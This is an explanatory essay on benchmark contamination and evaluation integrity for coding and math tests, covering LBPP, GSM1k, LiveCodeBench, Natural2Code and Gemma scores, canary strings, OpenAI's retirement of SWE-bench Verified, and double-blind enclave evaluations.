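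People with experience of programming contests wrote LBPP, either from scratch or with ideas from textbooks that were not freely available online. They had to write problems that one of Cohere's strong internal models couldn't solve, and about a third of their suggestions failed a review for originality, difficulty and clarity. All 28 models tested scored lower on LBPP than on HumanEval. GPT-4 fell from 82% to 53% and Mistral Large from 92% to 50%. These drops are not evidence of memorization, because the LBPP problems were selected for difficulty.

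Mistral Large fell from first on HumanEval to fifth on LBPP, and Claude 3 Haiku from eighth to fourteenth, which Matton and colleagues saw as a possible sign of overfitting to the public tests. But the models in seventh to fifteenth place on LBPP are only 8 points apart, and the standard error of the difference between two such models is about 5 points, so much of the change in ranking could be chance. Mistral Large's fall is harder to attribute to chance, because it led GPT-4 by 10 points on HumanEval and trailed it by 3 on LBPP, a change of about two standard errors. Still, with 28 models to compare, a few changes of that size would occur by chance, and a harder test can reorder models that were trained on neither test.

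The group also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on matched difficulty in the same way. They added evol-instruct, a popular set of about 110,000 coding prompts with answers written by language models, to a Cohere model's training data. The model's HumanEval score rose by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%, while its score on the harder LBPP didn't change. Many evol-instruct prompts describe the same task as a HumanEval problem, so the HumanEval gain could come from leaked problems or from practice on very similar ones.

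Matton and colleagues published LBPP with its solutions, although they expected it to leak as HumanEval had. LBPP is therefore a fresh test only for models whose training data predates its release.

GSM1k comes closer to a matched test, though it covers school mathematics, not code. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, introduced it in 2024. They had people write 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K, a public test, and checked that the two sets were about equally hard for humans. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while leading models, including Google's and OpenAI's, showed little or no drop. Both tests have more than a thousand problems, so a drop of about 3 points would be statistically significant for a model that solves 80%. The result doesn't rule out HumanEval leakage in the same models, because a developer may have kept one test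 out of its training data and missed another.

LiveCodeBench, which Naman Jain and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes its problems from programming-contest sites and records each one's publication date. A problem published after a model's training data ends can't be in that data. Researchers can therefore compare a model's results on older and newer problems. Jain's group found that a DeepSeek coding model did much worse on problems from the practice site LeetCode that were published from September 2023 onwards, which suggested that it had trained on some of the earlier ones.

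But contest problems vary in difficulty from month to month, and a narrow range of dates contains few of them. A drop in a model's score is better evidence of contamination if it begins at that model's cutoff date and models with later cutoffs don't show a drop at that date. Developers also have to report their cutoff dates accurately, including those for post-training data.

### Natural2Code after Gemini 1.0

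Google kept using Natural2Code after the Gemini 1.0 launch. LLM Stats lists Gemini 2.0 Flash at 92.9%, the highest of eight models, but mistakenly links the score to the paper for a different test, NaturalCodeBench. In *NaturalCodeBench*, GPT-4 ranks first among 39 models with about 53%, so a reader who followed the link could conclude that Gemini 2.0 Flash was 40 points better than GPT-4. On Natural2Code, however, GPT-4 scored 73.9% in Google's table.

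Google also used Natural2Code to test Gemma, its family of smaller models that anyone can download. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2025) identifies Natural2Code as the held-out dataset from Gemini 1.0 and gives scores for two generations of models. The table below shows some of these scores, all from post-trained models except those in the first column.

| Model | HumanEval, before post-training | HumanEval | Natural2Code | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
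|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.2% | 40.2% | 68.3% | 59.2% | 20.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 51.2% | 51.8% | 77.3% | 67.4% | 29.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 36.0% | 71.3% | 70.3% | 63.2% | 23.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48.8% | 87.8% | 84.5% | 74.4% | 39.0% |

Gemma 3 4B scores only 2 to 4 points higher than Gemma 2 9B on Natural2Code, MBPP and LiveCodeBench, but 31 points higher on HumanEval. From Gemma 2 27B to Gemma 3 27B, the HumanEval score rises by 36 points and the Natural2Code score by 7. These gaps are too large to be chance, and contamination of Gemma 3's training data would produce them.

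The contamination would have had to enter during post-training, because the pre-trained 27B models score about the same on HumanEval. The Gemma Team removed test problems from the pre-training data. The post-training filters they listed cover personal information, toxic outputs and duplicates, among other things, but not test problems.

A fault in the older scores is at least as likely. Post-training changed the HumanEval scores of the Gemma 2 models by one problem at most, which is odd for a step that usually improves coding. Gemma 2 27B also scored 25.5 points lower on HumanEval than on Natural2Code, a wider gap than any in Google's 2023 table. Perhaps the prompt didn't suit the Gemma 2 models, or the grading software misread their answers. If leaked tests had caused the jump, MBPP scores would probably have jumped too, since MBPP is also public and about as old as HumanEval, but they rose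 by about as much as Natural2Code scores.

The scores therefore don't establish whether Gemma 3 memorized HumanEval. The second public test is still useful, because the case for contamination would look much stronger with only HumanEval and Natural2Code.

Natural2Code was thus in use at least until March 2025, when the Gemma 3 report came out. In July, *Gemini 2.5* (2025) used other tests to support its claims about coding, including LiveCodeBench, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4*, a model page from 2026, also uses LiveCodeBench. It lists 80.0% for the largest Gemma 4 model and 29.1% for Gemma 3 27B, but the table above lists 39.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The problems or the test settings must have differed, so LiveCodeBench scores from different sources are not directly comparable. Google may have turned to harder tests because models were approaching the maximum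 score on Natural2Code.

### Better filters and the marker-string dispute

Developers can keep using public tests if they get better at excluding them from training data. For Gemini 2.5, Google supplemented its search for matching text with a search for passages of similar meaning and a method that uses a model to detect test material. Both additions could find reworded copies that ordinary overlap searches miss.

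A simpler safeguard is a canary string, a unique series of characters that test makers put in a test's files so that developers can exclude any document containing it from training data. BIG-bench popularized the idea in 2022, and other benchmarks built their own markers around its string. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce the BIG-bench string, as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could earlier.

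Critics argue that Google left test material in Gemini 3's training data that it could easily have removed. A Google employee confirmed that the company doesn't exclude documents just because they contain a benchmark's marker string. Instead, it removes text that includes benchmark questions, with or without the marker. The employee considered this a stronger filter because it also catches copies whose marker has been removed, but would have preferred to use both filters.

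A model that can reproduce the string must have trained on documents that contain it. Those documents need not include any test problems, because the string also appears in blog posts and other discussions of AI evaluation. But a page with the string might discuss a test problem in different words, which a search for the question's text could miss. Excluding documents with the string would have had little downside, so the critics are right that Google passed up a useful precaution. They have not shown that Gemini 3 trained on the answers to a particular test or that any of its scores are too high.

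### Coding benchmarks that OpenAI dropped in 2026

OpenAI found more direct evidence of contamination in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a real problem in an open-source Python project. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same.

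OpenAI had given GPT-5 the tasks and their solutions, and told it to find out what three other models had memorized. For each task, GPT-5 had 15 turns to try different prompts. A second model then judged how much task-specific information the responses contained, and in the strongest cases OpenAI also checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID.

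Memorization especially helps on this benchmark because some tests check for details that the task description leaves out. One task involving the software Django required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that the parameter had been added around the version used in the task. An experienced Django programmer might know this too, so it isn't quite the same as memorizing a benchmark. OpenAI found evidence that models did better on tasks they had seen, but it did not estimate how many points contamination had added to a model's overall score.

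OpenAI's other reason, besides leakage, was flawed tasks. The company had audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark). Many of the tests rejected working programs.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice later in the year because of flawed tasks rather than leakage. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. Software engineers judged 249 of the 731 tasks broken, while a review by AI agents and a researcher put the number at 200.

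The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The engineers found that about 9% of the tasks had tests that were too lenient, which leaves roughly 25% with other faults, mostly ones that should make a correct solution fail. A model without inside knowledge might therefore reach about 75%. Models that scored higher may have guessed what the tests required from the surrounding code or remembered the original solutions. OpenAI did not distinguish between these explanations, though its February check had found some contamination on SWE-Bench Pro, much less than on SWE-bench Verified.

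Benchmarks also go out of use because models become too good at them. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, removed the science test GPQA Diamond from its index for that reason. In the same update, it gave more weight to held-out tests to make the index harder to game.

### What private tests protect and what they hide

A month later, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its index, which based 60% of the score on tests with private problems or held-out answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had just entered the previous version in fourth place and fell to ninth in the new one. Pearl (2026), in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*, connected the change to "benchmaxxing", the practice of training models on old test questions found online.

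The fall is weak evidence of that. Artificial Analysis had added two tests, revised three and removed three others, so the versions differed in much more than secrecy. Pearl reported another explanation from the physicist Stephen Hsu, who said that Chinese labs had not prioritized mathematics and science. The detailed scores fit his explanation fairly well, since one of Kimi's two largest gaps to the leading model was on a new set of scientific research tasks.

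AA-Omniscience, one of the revised tests, measures knowledge and how often models make things up. Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had been public or had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones. Scores fell by 2 points on average, and the median fall was 0.6. Removing easy questions would lower scores anyway, so there is little sign that the public questions had inflated scores much.

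Private test questions can also reach developers through testing itself, because outsiders usually test a commercial model by sending prompts to its developer's servers. Matton and colleagues point out that a developer may later select some of the prompts it receives, have people write answers to them, and use the results as training data. The Gemini Team tested GPT-4 on Natural2Code through OpenAI's API, so OpenAI's servers received the prompts in 2023, though not the unit tests. Developers can promise not to keep such prompts, but the test's owner has to trust them.

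Keeping a test private also makes its mistakes harder to find. Liu and colleagues could correct HumanEval's faulty solutions, and OpenAI could count the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, because those tasks were public. Nobody outside Google can do the same for Natural2Code. A company with a private test can decide which scores to publish after seeing them, and outsiders can't measure the missing ones.

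An independent organization could run the test, which would reduce the risk of selective reporting. But it would normally still have to send its prompts to the developer or persuade the developer to hand over the model. In August 2026 Google announced a pilot that avoids this choice. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test that brings the model and the prompts together only inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents its operator is not supposed to be able to read.

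According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, tested it with unreleased prompts from the benchmark consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts. OpenMined, a nonprofit, supplied the software that let each side approve and run code without seeing the other's material. Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses, and the testers could not see the model's weights.

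Such a system could have let Google test GPT-4 on Natural2Code without showing OpenAI the problems, if OpenAI had been willing to put GPT-4 in an enclave. But it protects a test only while the test is running, and can't detect whether the problems had already leaked or resemble others in the training data. The enclaves in the pilot ran on Google's cloud service, so the testers relied on cryptographic checks to confirm that Google could not look inside. The public still can't inspect the prompts for errors or judge how hard they are.
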